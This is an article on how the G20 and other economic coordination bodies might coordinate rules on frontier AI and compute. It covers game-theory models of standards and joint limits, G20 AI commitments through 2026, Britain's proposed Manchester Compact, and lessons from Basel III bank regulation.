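# How the G20 and other economic bodies could coordinate rules on frontier AI and compute

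## Economic coordination bodies and what they could agree on AI

Economic coordination bodies are the organisations and regular meetings through which governments align their rules on banking, tax, trade and money laundering. Some are founded on a treaty and have a large permanent staff. Others, including the G20, are yearly cycles of meetings that end in an agreed text. Several of these bodies have taken up artificial intelligence since 2019, and Radu (2024) argued in *The G20 and Global AI Governance* that the G20 could play a significant part in steering how the world governs it. Her argument covered AI in general. A narrower and harder question is whether such bodies, or a new one modelled on them, could coordinate rules for the most capable AI systems and the computing power behind them.

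### Frontier AI and compute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software and describe a photograph, whereas earlier AI programs usually did only one such job. A law that names particular models quickly becomes outdated because newer models overtake them.

Governments already share a definition of AI, but it covers much more than frontier AI. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which its members revised in 2023 and 2024, defines an AI system as any machine-based system that works out from its input what to produce, whether that is a prediction, text, images, a recommendation or a decision. This definition includes email spam filters as well as the largest models, so it does not identify which AI is powerful enough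 to need rules of its own.

Compute can mean the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI, or the amount of calculation that equipment performs. The unit of calculation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a training run's size is its total number of FLOPs. Some laws set a compute threshold, an amount of training calculation above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer.

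Economic bodies have a particular reason to look at compute because it consists of physical goods that firms buy, sell and ship. It is also scarce and unevenly distributed. Radu notes that a few large technology companies dominate cloud computing, and warns that countries without adequate access to this infrastructure risk falling behind in AI.

### The bodies and whether their decisions bind

The G20 is a forum of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. Its members account for two-thirds of the world's population and 85% of global GDP, according to Radu. It began in 1999 as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors after the Asian financial crisis, and heads of government began meeting in the same format during the 2008 crisis (Bradford and Coulibaly, 2025, *Strengthening cooperation for a changing world*). The G20 works by consensus, has no permanent secretariat,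 and issues declarations that are not legally binding. Each year one member holds the presidency, hosts the meetings, sets the agenda and drafts the texts. The United States holds the presidency in 2026.

The G7 is older and smaller than the G20. Its members are seven rich democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the European Union also takes part. Its agreements are political promises without legal force. In 2023 its members started the Hiroshima AI Process, which led to a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers.

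The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has 38 member countries, most of them wealthy, and a permanent staff in Paris. China, India and Brazil are not members. Its governing council can adopt Decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain, or Recommendations, which are not binding, though governments are expected to do their best to follow them. The council chose a Recommendation for AI. Countries outside the OECD can sign up to it, and in 2019 G20 leaders welcomed a set of principles drawn from it.

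G20 leaders created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) at their London summit in April 2009, out of an earlier forum in which emerging economies had less of a voice. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 jurisdictions and the European Union, along with international institutions and standard-setting committees. Under its articles of association, last amended in Madrid (FSB, 2025), members decide by consensus, the policies they agree on are not legally binding, and any member can opt out of a decision that conflicts with its own law or policy.

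Bank supervisors set minimum standards for bank regulation through the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision (BCBS). The committee has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, according to *International organizations*, an overview by the Polish financial supervisor, KNF. Its decisions have no legal force under its *Charter*, but members commit to writing the standards into national law on an agreed timetable and to undergoing reviews of how well they have done so. Many countries outside the committee also adopt the standards, and *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* treats this as a leading case of powerful informal law.

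The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. Indonesia is its 40th member (FATF Ministers, 2024), and the FATF and its regional sister bodies together cover more than 200 jurisdictions (FATF, 2026). The *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (FATF, 2019) creates no legal rights or obligations, but members commit to implement the standards in full and to accept peer review. Other members examine each member's rules and practice, and the FATF publishes the results. It also publicly lists countries that fall short.

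Unlike the other bodies discussed here, the World Trade Organization (WTO) has agreements that are treaties, and a member can bring a legal complaint against another. Its 166 members account for 98% of global trade, according to the Congressional Research Service's *World Trade Organization* (2026). Enforcement is weak because the Appellate Body, which hears appeals, has not functioned since December 2019, as the European Parliament's *The European Union and the World Trade Organization* explains. It still had no members in March 2026, and the United States Studies Centre's *What is the future for the World Trade Organization* calls the whole dispute mechanism useless. A commentary published by the Washington International Trade Association, *‘Broken’, ‘Moribund’ — Journalists Need a Better Thesaurus on the WTO*, rejects that view, pointing out that first-stage panels still issue rulings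 as normal. Both descriptions fit the facts, because the system still works when governments accept a panel's ruling, but a government can escape a ruling by appealing to the empty Appellate Body.

The main power of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) is lending. It has 191 member countries and, by its own figures, can lend them about $1 trillion. Each member has a quota, roughly in line with its place in the world economy, that sets both its financial commitment and its voting power. The IMF binds borrowers through loan conditions. In the Asian crisis of 1997–1998, as Bradford and Coulibaly describe, it tied large support packages to sharp interest rate rises and tighter budgets.

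These bodies mostly produce soft law, meaning agreed principles or standards that are not legally binding but that states may write into their own law. Whether soft law is enough for AI depends on what governments want to agree on.

### Four depths of coordination

The shallowest form of coordination is sharing information, which doesn't require any government to change its rules. Governments tell one another about accidents and misuse, exchange the results of tests on new models, and give notice of laws they are preparing. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision (BCBS) lists exchanging information first among its activities, before setting standards. The OECD's AI Recommendation encourages members to develop internationally comparable indicators of AI research and deployment.

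Governments could go a step further and agree on common standards, such as which tests a developer should run to find out whether a model can help with a cyberattack, or what a report on a serious incident should contain. Each country would keep its own regulator and its own law, but the content of the rules would converge. OECD governments have already agreed to promote consensus-based global technical standards for AI, without specifying any.

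With mutual recognition, one country accepts another's test in place of its own. If Japan recognised the work of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models and researches their risks, a developer whose model AISI had examined would not need a second examination in Japan. The two countries could keep different laws by relying on functional equivalence, the principle that different national laws satisfy a common standard if they produce comparable results. The Basel Committee already has a version of this principle, under which a member that cannot copy a standard literally into its law should seek the greatest possible equivalence in the standard and in its outcome.

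Joint limits are the deepest form of coordination. States agree that they, or companies on their territory, will not do something they otherwise could, such as train a model above a certain size, build a system with a certain dangerous ability, or accumulate chips beyond a ceiling. These limits change what AI companies may build, whereas a common testing standard changes how a country checks them. A government that suspects its rivals of ignoring a limit will find the limit much harder to accept.

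### Reasons to coordinate, and reasons to hold off

A company can train a model in one country and serve users in a hundred others, so a regulator's mistake can affect people abroad. Economic bodies know this problem from finance. In 1997, a loss of confidence in the exchange rates of Thailand and Malaysia spread to South Korea and Indonesia, and this contagion led to the creation of the G20. The G20 began as a forum for finance ministers and became a forum for leaders after the 2008 crisis. Bradford and Coulibaly, who generally admire it, leave open how much of its early effectiveness came from the urgency of that crisis. If governments used the G20 for AI before a comparable shock, they would be relying on it in conditions where there is less evidence that it works.

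A more everyday reason to coordinate is cost. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) points to datasets of more than 200 American state and federal laws and regulations on AI and more than 1,400 international standards related to it. It reports that firms no longer know which of these to follow, or whom to hire to check that they comply. If ten countries each require their own safety test, a developer has to pay for ten tests, which is harder for a start-up than for a large company. The paper proposes "regulatory interoperability", an intentional overlap and consistency between different countries' rules, and expects this to help trade and lower the barriers facing new firms.

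They also expect it to reduce venue shopping, in which a firm that operates across borders chooses the jurisdiction with the mildest rules. Financial regulators have long shared this worry, and the members of the FSB name a "level playing field" among the purposes of their charter. Even if few AI companies ever move, a government that fears losing them may weaken its rules in advance.

A government that fears falling behind has a reason to want its rivals under common rules and a reason to stay out of those rules itself. Faveri and colleagues describe how the Trump administration revoked its predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025 and adopted one that committed the country to sustaining and enhancing American dominance in the field. A government with that aim can still favour common test formats, which would help its companies sell abroad, but it has much less reason to favour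 a ceiling on what they may build. Countries with little compute have a different concern, because a limit that held everyone at their current level would also preserve the gap between them and the leaders.

Another objection is to uniformity itself. Radu reports an ongoing disagreement over whether a single global approach would suit the needs of different regions or preserve existing imbalances of power. Functional equivalence partly answers this objection by letting countries reach the same result through different laws, but it does not help a country that disputes the result or had no voice in choosing it.

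Shared rules can also entrench poor ideas. Faveri and colleagues observe that rule-makers who copy existing rules make the landscape simpler but entrench whatever they copy, while those who write new ones may improve on the old but add confusion. Revising a shared rule can take years. OECD members adopted their definition of an AI system in 2019 and revised it in November 2023, partly to make clear that it covered systems that generate content. The next full report on the Recommendation is due within five years of its latest revision, and later ones at least every ten years. That timetable can work for broad principles, but probably not for a technical test for frontier models, which the body that set it would have to be able to change within months.

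### Why a common test format can enforce itself

Two small examples from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide, help to sort these cases. The numbers in them are illustrative and serve only to show how each side ranks the outcomes, because nobody has measured what a government gains or loses from AI rules in such units.

In the first example, two regulators each choose a format for safety tests, X or Y. Either would work. If both pick the same format, developers run a single test and each regulator can read the other's results, so each gains 3. If they pick different formats, each gains 1. Each cell of the table lists regulator A's gain first.

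| | B chooses format X | B chooses format Y |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses format X | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| A chooses format Y | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Suppose A and B have agreed on X. If A switches to Y while B stays with X, A's gain falls from 3 to 1, and B would lose the same amount by switching alone. Neither has any reason to break the agreement, so it holds without inspectors, fines or a treaty.

The regulators need a way to settle on the same format. If each tossed a coin without consulting the other, they would match half the time, and each would gain 2 on average. If they met and talked first, that average would rise to 3. G20 summits are well suited to this kind of problem, even though critics have long dismissed them as "talk shops", as Bradford and Coulibaly note.

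Regulators may disagree about which format is better. Suppose A values a match on X at 4 and a match on Y at 3, B values them the other way round, and a mismatch is worth 1 to each. They then have a reason to bargain, and the stronger party may well get its way. But once they agree on a format, the party that preferred the other one gets 3 by keeping to the agreement and only 1 by switching, so the agreement holds without enforcement.

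### Why a joint limit needs detection and a penalty

In the second example, two states each decide whether to hold back from a risky line of AI development or race ahead. If both hold back, each gains 3. If both race, each gains 1, because they run the risk without winning a lead. If one races while the other holds back, the one that races gains 4 and the other gains 0.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
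|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| State races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The state does better by racing whatever the rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A joint declaration does not help, because each side would still gain a point by breaking it.

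To change the outcome, somebody has to change the payoffs. Suppose that other parties detect cheating with probability p, and that detection costs the cheater F. A state that faces a restrained rival gets 3 if it complies. If it cheats, it gets 4 minus the expected penalty, or 4 − pF. It therefore complies when

3 ≥ 4 − pF, which is the same as pF ≥ 1.

If the expected penalty is exactly 1, the state is indifferent, and the example assumes that it then complies. With a penalty of F = 4, the chance of detection must be at least 25%, and with F = 2 it must be at least 50%. With F = 1 detection must be certain, and with any smaller penalty no amount of inspection is enough to ensure compliance.

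The rival can impose the penalty itself, without a court, by racing for the next two rounds after a proven breach. The cheater then collects 1 instead of 3 in each round, losing 4 in total before any discount for time. The penalty could also come from outside the race, through lost access to markets, chips or loans.

Restraint may be harder to sustain than the 25% figure implies, for two reasons. First, the temptation to cheat may be larger. If successful cheating is worth T instead of 4, the condition becomes pF ≥ T − 3. A government that believes a lead in AI would be decisive might put T at 10, and then a penalty of 4 fails to deter it even when detection is certain. Second, states may not trust each other, and the condition applies only to a state that expects its rival to hold back. If both are racing, it is unclear who would punish whom, and without a penalty racing remains the better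 reply to racing. Verification, which means checking that a party keeps its promises without relying on its word, therefore has to reassure honest states as well as deter cheats, before either side loses patience.

Common standards and joint limits therefore need different institutions. To agree on a test format, governments need a place to meet, technical staff who can draft, and a published text. Consensus and soft law suit this work because a member that agrees to the text generally wants to follow it. A joint limit requires evidence that rivals will accept and a penalty that reliably falls on whoever breaks it, and a body that is good at drafting may have neither.

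The other two depths of coordination, information sharing and mutual recognition, fall in between. Sharing information is easy until it is commercially or militarily sensitive, when each government would like to receive more than it gives. Mutual recognition resembles choosing a test format until someone has to set the pass mark. A country that certifies models leniently could attract developers while its partners carry part of the risk, a temptation with the same structure as the restraint example. Banking supervisors face it too, since any country could favour its own banks with softer rules, and this is a good reason for the Basel Committee to combine its standards with reviews of its members.

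The FATF, the WTO and the IMF come closest of the eight bodies to having penalties of their own. The FATF lists countries publicly, the WTO allows trade retaliation under agreed rules, and the IMF attaches conditions to its loans. They built these tools for dirty money, trade barriers and balance-of-payments crises, and none of the eight employs inspectors for data centres or AI laboratories. Under a joint limit on frontier AI, someone else would have to detect violations, such as national intelligence services or a new inspectorate.

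## How the G20 makes AI commitments and what becomes of them

The G20 has no inspectors and no penalties, so it acts on AI through agreed texts. Officials, ministers and leaders all work on a text before it becomes a commitment, and each government then decides whether and how to carry it out. Any of these steps can weaken the commitment.

### From the host's agenda to national action

The G20 presidency first chooses the year's subjects. The sherpas, officials who negotiate on behalf of each leader, then settle early on what the summit should try to agree. Jonathan Black, a former British sherpa, said they tend to set that framework at their first meetings, in December or January, and at another in March, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of reporting by Politico. Officials in working groups negotiate the wording on their own subjects, and the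 responsible ministers meet to approve it. Finance ministers and central bank governors hold a parallel series of meetings.

At the summit, leaders can adopt a ministerial text, mention it in a sentence of their declaration, or leave it out. Any one member can block a joint text. The presidency can then issue a chair's statement, which it writes alone and which records no agreements, as The Rio Times explains in *G20 Talks Done, Miami Summit Is Next Test* (2026).

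AI first went through this process in 2019. Trade and digital ministers presented the G20 AI Principles on 9 June, and leaders endorsed them in Osaka less than three weeks later. The principles cover inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. The OECD had already drafted them, which probably explains much of the speed.

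Later summits added little that governments had to act on. In Riyadh in 2020, leaders acknowledged a collection of national policies that advance the principles. In Rome in 2021, they welcomed a similar collection on helping small firms adopt AI. These collections let governments see what others are doing without obliging them to do the same.

### How every member scored 100%

No G20 office checks whether members keep their promises. The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto, an outside body, chooses some of each summit's commitments and looks for national action on them. The nine it chose from the New Delhi summit of September 2023 included the leaders' promise to promote international cooperation on AI and to "further discussions on international governance for AI".

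Raina and Batra (2024), in *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report*, describe how the group scored that promise. Analysts looked at what each member did between 11 September 2023 and 10 October 2024 and gave it one of three marks:

- +1 if it acted to promote international cooperation on AI and also to further discussions on how to govern it internationally
- 0 if it promoted cooperation but did nothing for the discussions on governance
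- −1 if it did neither

All 19 member countries and the European Union received +1, so the average was +1.00, which the group also expresses as 100%. The African Union does not appear in the table.

The perfect score on AI is weak evidence that soft law works, because the test was easy to pass. Under the group's guidelines, a verbal affirmation can count as promoting cooperation, as does working in the OECD to share knowledge about AI. Argentina's entry, for example, lists a seminar on web accessibility and AI that the country organised with a regional telecommunications body, where a panel discussed the need for regulatory measures. It also lists a conference on AI and digital sovereignty, and Argentina's decision to join a group of countries that support a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers.

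The same entry includes the United Nations General Assembly's resolution on AI, adopted by consensus in March 2024. Because no country voted against it, the analysts could have credited it to every other G20 country as well. A single UN resolution could therefore count heavily towards fulfilling the promise the G20 made in New Delhi, whether or not the G20 influenced the resolution.

The analysts applied their method openly, and the weakness lies mainly in the promise they scored. Leaders had promised to keep talking, which governments would have done anyway. The score does not show whether a government wrote a law, tested a model or required a company to report an accident. It also does not separate the G20's effect from other influences on AI policy during those thirteen months, when governments had many other reasons to hold meetings about it.

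A more demanding commitment would give the monitors something to measure. If leaders promised that each member would require developers to report serious incidents within a fixed number of days, monitors could check each member's law for that deadline. But leaders would find such a promise much harder to agree on.

### Johannesburg without the United States

The United States did not attend the November 2025 Johannesburg summit and declined to join its declaration, partly because of concerns about the host. The other leaders adopted the declaration anyway. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* reports that they called for AI to be "human-centered" and "development-oriented". They also linked AI to trustworthy data governance, public digital infrastructure and help for countries with little capacity of their own.

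The commentary presents this as a sign that other countries were moving ahead on AI governance and that Washington risked being left out. Later events support only part of that reading. The other countries did show that they could agree on a text without the United States. But the United States took over the presidency within weeks, and less than ten months later G20 ministers endorsed an American-proposed document with very different priorities. The United States lost little by missing the summit because it was about to take over the agenda.

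The Johannesburg summit also showed that the G20 can adopt a declaration by consensus among only the members who attend. An absent member cannot block the declaration, but it has no reason to feel committed to it either. The absence of the United States is a serious gap for frontier AI, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American companies.

### What ministers agreed in Chapel Hill

On 1 September 2026, Stan reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (2026) that a White House official had said the United States, which held the G20 presidency that year, would press other members not to establish new AI oversight bodies. The next day, ministers meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, agreed on the G20's *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026).

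Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said that all G20 nations, including China and Russia, had endorsed the principles. Press coverage suggested that the United States had got what it wanted. According to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*, the document calls on members to take a sector-by-sector approach and avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI.

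The published text contains no such instruction. It has 24 principles, sorted under research, commercialisation and adoption, and none of them mentions new regulatory bodies. The words "artificial intelligence" do not appear in it. The closest passages are under adoption, where ministers aim to apply existing sector-specific frameworks "where appropriate" and to focus any new regulation on "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address".

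Under a sector-by-sector approach, a medicines regulator would deal with AI in drug design and a banking supervisor with AI in lending. That leaves less work for a new AI agency, which may be why reporters, or the officials who briefed them, arrived at the stronger reading. But a government could set up such an agency and still fully follow the principles, as long as it concluded that some problem falls outside every existing regulator's field. A model that helps to build its own successor may be one such problem.

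Ministers also call on members to develop their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty" over emerging technologies, while leaving them free to take part in international discussions. The sovereignty clause helps the United States refuse an international regime, but it also helps governments that want stricter rules than Washington likes, because they can say the G20 called on them to develop their own policies.

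The second half of that sentence is weaker than the commitment leaders made in New Delhi in 2023, when they promised to further discussions on the international governance of AI. In 2026, ministers only allow for engagement in those discussions, so a government that takes no part would not be breaking a commitment.

The text leans clearly towards Washington's view, although it does not contain the commitment against new bodies that the White House had said it would seek. Ministers aim to consider the opportunity cost of delayed adoption when they evaluate rules, to offer supervised exemptions from some regulations, and to promote voluntary international cooperation. None of the 24 principles deals with tests for dangerous abilities, incident reports or the amount of compute that goes into a model, and the word "safety" does not appear.

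The longer *Innovation Ministerial Statement*, which the G20 (2026) ministers issued on the same day, mentions AI by name. It acknowledges the earlier G20 AI Principles and focuses mostly on AI in public services, workers' skills, intellectual property and supply chains. It also affirms that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs" through competition. Consumers may be able to judge price and usefulness, but they are badly placed to police a model that helps someone else attack a hospital, because the people harmed may not be customers.

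In the statement, ministers encourage all members to advance measurement science for AI. They also say AI could help compare standards between trading partners, so that companies face less duplicate testing. Supporters of common tests could use either passage, because an agreed format for testing frontier models would fit under both.

According to Business Standard, leaders will consider the Carolina Principles for formal adoption at their summit on 14–15 December 2026, at President Trump's golf resort in Doral, Florida. They could still add a sentence opposing new bodies to the text there, if no member blocks it.

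### Where consensus breaks down

The agreement in Chapel Hill looks more impressive given that finance ministers and central bank governors had ended their meeting in Asheville one day earlier without a joint communiqué. The US Treasury said that China had objected to several points, reportedly including the terms "imbalances" and "non-market policies", according to A News in *China asks US to follow 'equal consultation' after no consensus at G20 meeting* (2026). China's foreign ministry expressed "deep regret" and asked the presidency to respect members' legitimate concerns.

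China accepted one American draft and refused another within two days, probably because of what it would have had to concede in each. By signing the economic statement, China would have agreed that countries should abandon practices that Washington accuses it of. The Carolina Principles contain no accusations, and members may apply them "in a flexible manner". Ministers reached consensus on technology by choosing language that was compatible with what each government was already doing. A rule that restrained a particular company or country would not have that advantage.

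Foreign ministers failed to agree on a joint text in Atlanta on 31 October. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, released a chair's statement that mentioned no agreements. Diplomats told the Associated Press that this had long been the plan, because of differences over the wars in Ukraine and Iran, American tariffs and Chinese moves in the South China Sea, according to the Los Angeles Times' *G-20 foreign ministers end Atlanta meeting without consensus on key issues* (2026). The statement dealt with energy, shipping routes, critical minerals, food and Ebola, according to A News' *G20 foreign ministers conclude Atlanta meeting with focus on energy security* (2026). None of the disputes concerns AI, but disputes over other subjects can block a joint declaration and any AI commitment in it, even one that every member supports.

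The problem predates the American presidency. In October 2025, under South Africa's presidency, a meeting of finance ministers ended with a chair's summary. *G20 issues Chair Summary highlighting global economic resilience amid risks*, by Shalal, Gumbi and Parakozov, noted that such summaries had become a feature of meetings without a formal consensus. Such a summary may be informative, but it contains no commitments for the monitors in Toronto to score.

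In Atlanta, members also disagreed about who should attend. The Trump administration did not invite South Africa, a full member, although others objected. European diplomats objected to the presence of Russia's foreign minister, and Rubio cancelled the traditional group photograph. In practice, a G20 host can evidently exclude a member for a year by withholding invitations. The Carolina Principles open with "We, Ministers of the G20 who assembled in Chapel Hill", which allows for such absences. If South Africa was also missing there, Lutnick's "all" nations included only those the United States had invited.

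Even the technology's name is now disputed. Trump announced in September that he had renamed artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", and no other country has followed. After a side meeting in Atlanta, the United States, Australia, India and Japan published a joint statement that used the new term six times, each time with an asterisk. According to the footnote, the term refers to artificial intelligence in the other three countries. Specialists have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. A leaders' declaration that used Trump's term without a footnote could therefore be read as covering either every AI product on the market or only systems that don't exist yet.

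### Whether the wording matters

Defenders of the G20 argue that its language matters even though it isn't binding. Governments act as if it matters. Lutnick called the work of getting every participating country to agree "enormous", and China was willing to see a communiqué fail over a few phrases. This effort shows that governments value the wording, but not that they intend to act on it. A minister may want a G20 endorsement for use at home, or as an argument against a foreign regulator, without planning to change anything.

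The G20's 2019 AI principles have survived later changes of presidency. Leaders reaffirmed them in New Delhi, and ministers acknowledged them again in Chapel Hill, under a presidency that did not favor international rules on AI. Negotiators use each agreed text as the starting point for the next, and deleting a passage takes more effort than repeating it. Officials who want a safety commitment in 2027 can therefore cite the principle of robustness, security and safety that members accepted in 2019.

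An example of a government changing a law or a budget because of a G20 sentence on AI would settle the question. The compliance report does not provide one, because it recorded activity that matched the promise without examining what caused it. On this record, G20 language has affected what governments say to one another and how later texts begin, but it is unknown whether it has affected what governments require of AI companies. The record contains no case in which G20 language restrained a government that wanted to act differently.

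The G20 presidency rotates every year, which weakens even the effect of commitments on later texts. AI has stayed on the agenda, but the emphasis has changed with the host, from small firms in Rome to development in Johannesburg and faster adoption in Chapel Hill. Each host has about twelve months to turn its idea into a text, and the next is free to ignore it. A new host can also revive a subject that its predecessor neglected, as Britain hopes to do with safety.

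### Britain's plan for a Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, who became Britain's prime minister in July 2026, told the United Nations on 22 September that he would put AI "at the heart" of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He promised to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of parliament, that he wants leaders to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their Manchester summit, which IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates to 27–28 November 2027.

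The government gives its own account in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), a press release from the Prime Minister's Office. Its core principle is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", and it lists four guardrails. The table pairs each guardrail with questions that negotiators would have to answer before a government could apply it.

| Guardrail in the British plan | What negotiators would still have to settle |
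|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Which tests show that a model is under control, and what follows if it fails |
| Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly | What counts as an incident, who receives the report, and by when |
| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | Who chooses and pays the experts, and what they may see |
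| AI serves the public, science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Who may use the most capable models, and who decides |

Incident reports are a form of information sharing, and governments could agree on a format for them fairly easily. Independent checks would need a common standard, and perhaps mutual recognition. Human control could be the hardest of the four. Governments give up nothing by endorsing it as a general aim, but it would become a joint limit if a failed test meant that a company could not release or continue training a model.

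Enikos.gr's account suggests the guardrails are still rough. Burnham and his team reportedly worked on them over the weekend before the hearing. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who chairs the cross-party parliamentary group on AI, said the guardrails needed much more work. One of Burnham's Labour MPs told Politico that neither Beijing nor Washington had any idea what Britain wanted from the G20.

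### The AI Security Institute's letter and the promised standards

Burnham based his warning on a letter dated 29 November from Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the directors of AISI, which the institute published as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). In the passage Burnham read to the committee, which Byrne transcribed in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the directors write that AI companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence that this is speeding up development. They call it "highly uncertain" how far this process will go and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, which specialists call recursive self-improvement.

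The directors are firmer about the state of safety research. Current techniques have "significant limitations", and there is "no reliable evidence" that they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to extracts in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The directors conclude that on the current course AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they again stress their uncertainty. Enikos.gr reports that Burnham asked for a letter setting out the institute's strongest concerns, timed for his appearance. The concerns may still be right, but other governments may want to see the evidence before they negotiate on that basis.

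According to the press release, AISI will publish details of new international standards, for discussion, before the Florida summit. Andrew Strait, who led the institute's work on societal resilience until August, told Politico that fully formed standards would take years and that he expected something less. Even a partial draft would help, because G20 negotiators work from a text and AISI has the staff to write one. AISI's American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

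AISI's expertise depends on access to models that mostly come from American companies. *Թրամփի պատճառով Բերնհեմի՝ արհեստական բանականության (ԱԲ) ոլորտին առնչվող ծրագրերն արդեն իսկ խաթարվել* (2026), an Armenian article from mitk.am, reported in September that the White House had told OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain until American testers had cleared them. The article's source for this is unclear, so the report deserves caution. If it is accurate, Washington can slow the British plan without opposing it in the G20. Trump has also rejected the plan's premise, writing in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

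### The comparison with 2008

ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reports that Burnham recalled in his United Nations speech that the G20 had formed small working groups during the 2008 financial crisis. He said these had "worked", producing principles that each country then put into practice. The comparison is sound as a description of method, because a few officials can draft faster than twenty delegations and national regulators can apply the result under their own laws.

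The circumstances in 2008 differed from today's in ways that matter more than the method. Governments were already losing banks and tax revenue, and the United States wanted joint action. Ministries and central banks had supervisors with legal powers over the firms concerned. The FSB, created in response to that crisis, still continues the work between summits, including on AI in finance. Frontier AI has no equivalent body, and the United States, where the leading developers are based, is asking the G20 not to create one.

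The British government seems unwilling to rely on consensus. It has said that it wants to use its presidency to build a regulatory "coalition of the willing", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Countries that stay out of a coalition can't veto its commitments, but they aren't covered by them. At the United Nations in September, 22 countries backed a declaration from Finland and Norway on human control of frontier AI, but neither the United States nor Britain joined, mitk.am reports. If the United States and China stayed out of a Manchester Compact, most frontier developers would likewise be under governments that had made no commitments.

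Timing is another obstacle. Burnham told the committee that the world could not wait until November 2027, yet he plans to have the compact agreed only then. Politico's sources expect no separate session on technology in Florida. British officials intend to promote the four guardrails there in private conversations, and detailed talks would begin only in 2027. Companies decide much faster. On the day of Burnham's hearing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to make the model safer.

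Britain could call an early G20 summit on AI rather than wait for the scheduled one, though Burnham has not yet taken up this option. There is a precedent from the 2008 financial crisis, when G20 leaders held three summits in less than a year, in Washington in November 2008, London in April 2009 and Pittsburgh that September. In 2008, however, the leaders came because their own banks were failing.

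## Shared standards set by national supervisors

When G20 leaders met in 2008 and 2009, they set goals and deadlines for bank regulation, and officials who already supervised banks at home turned these into a common rulebook. No treaty obliged any country to adopt it, yet most large economies now apply most of it. Several proposals for an international AI body copy this arrangement.

### From a summit promise to national law

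Bank capital rules set how much of a bank's funding must come from its owners, whose money absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. At their Pittsburgh summit in September 2009, G20 leaders promised to develop stricter capital rules by the end of 2010 and aimed to have countries apply them by the end of 2012.

The FSB, which the leaders had created that April, tracked the whole reform programme. It looks for gaps in financial rules, agrees with its members which body should fill each one, and reports progress to the G20. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision handled bank capital, while similar committees write standards for insurers and securities markets.

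The Basel Committee's members would have to apply the rules they wrote. The central bank governors and heads of supervision who oversee the committee announced the main numbers in September 2010. G20 leaders endorsed them in Seoul in November, and the committee published the full standard, Basel III, in December. The negotiations took about fifteen months.

Basel III raised the minimum for the highest-quality capital, mainly shareholders' money, from 2% to 4.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets. It also added a 2.5% buffer, for a total of 7%. A bank that draws on the buffer can keep operating but must restrict dividends and bonuses.

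Under risk weighting, safer loans count for less. Suppose a bank has $60 billion of mortgages with a weight of 35% and $40 billion of company loans with a weight of 100%. Its risk-weighted assets are 0.35 × 60 + 1.00 × 40 = $61 billion, and 7% of that is about $4.3 billion.

Each country then had to put these numbers into its own law. Countries had agreed to start in January 2013 and raise the requirements in steps until January 2019. The European Union and the United States finished their rules in 2013 and began applying them in January 2014, a year late.

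The last step is public review. The Basel Committee's *Implementation of Basel standards* (2018) is one of a series of reports to G20 leaders on which members had adopted which parts. The FSB summarizes such findings in a table by country, with detailed notes. According to one note in the FSB (2018) edition, China had rules in force for its globally important banks but was still developing them for banks important mainly within China.

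Supervisors from other countries also compare each member's law with the Basel text and publish a grade. In December 2014 they graded the European Union "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades. The EU faced no fine or loss of access, and it kept some of the exemptions the reviewers had criticised.

### Why the second half of Basel III came late

The first half of Basel III was largely a success. By 2019, adoption of its core elements had "generally been timely", according to Shearman's *Financial Stability Board Publishes Progress Report*. A&O Shearman's *Financial Stability Board Publishes Report on Implementation of G20 Financial Regulatory Reforms* reports that all 24 FSB jurisdictions had the risk-based capital rules in place by October of that year.

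The second half, which the committee agreed in December 2017, has gone much less smoothly.

| Part of Basel III | Agreed start | European Union | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
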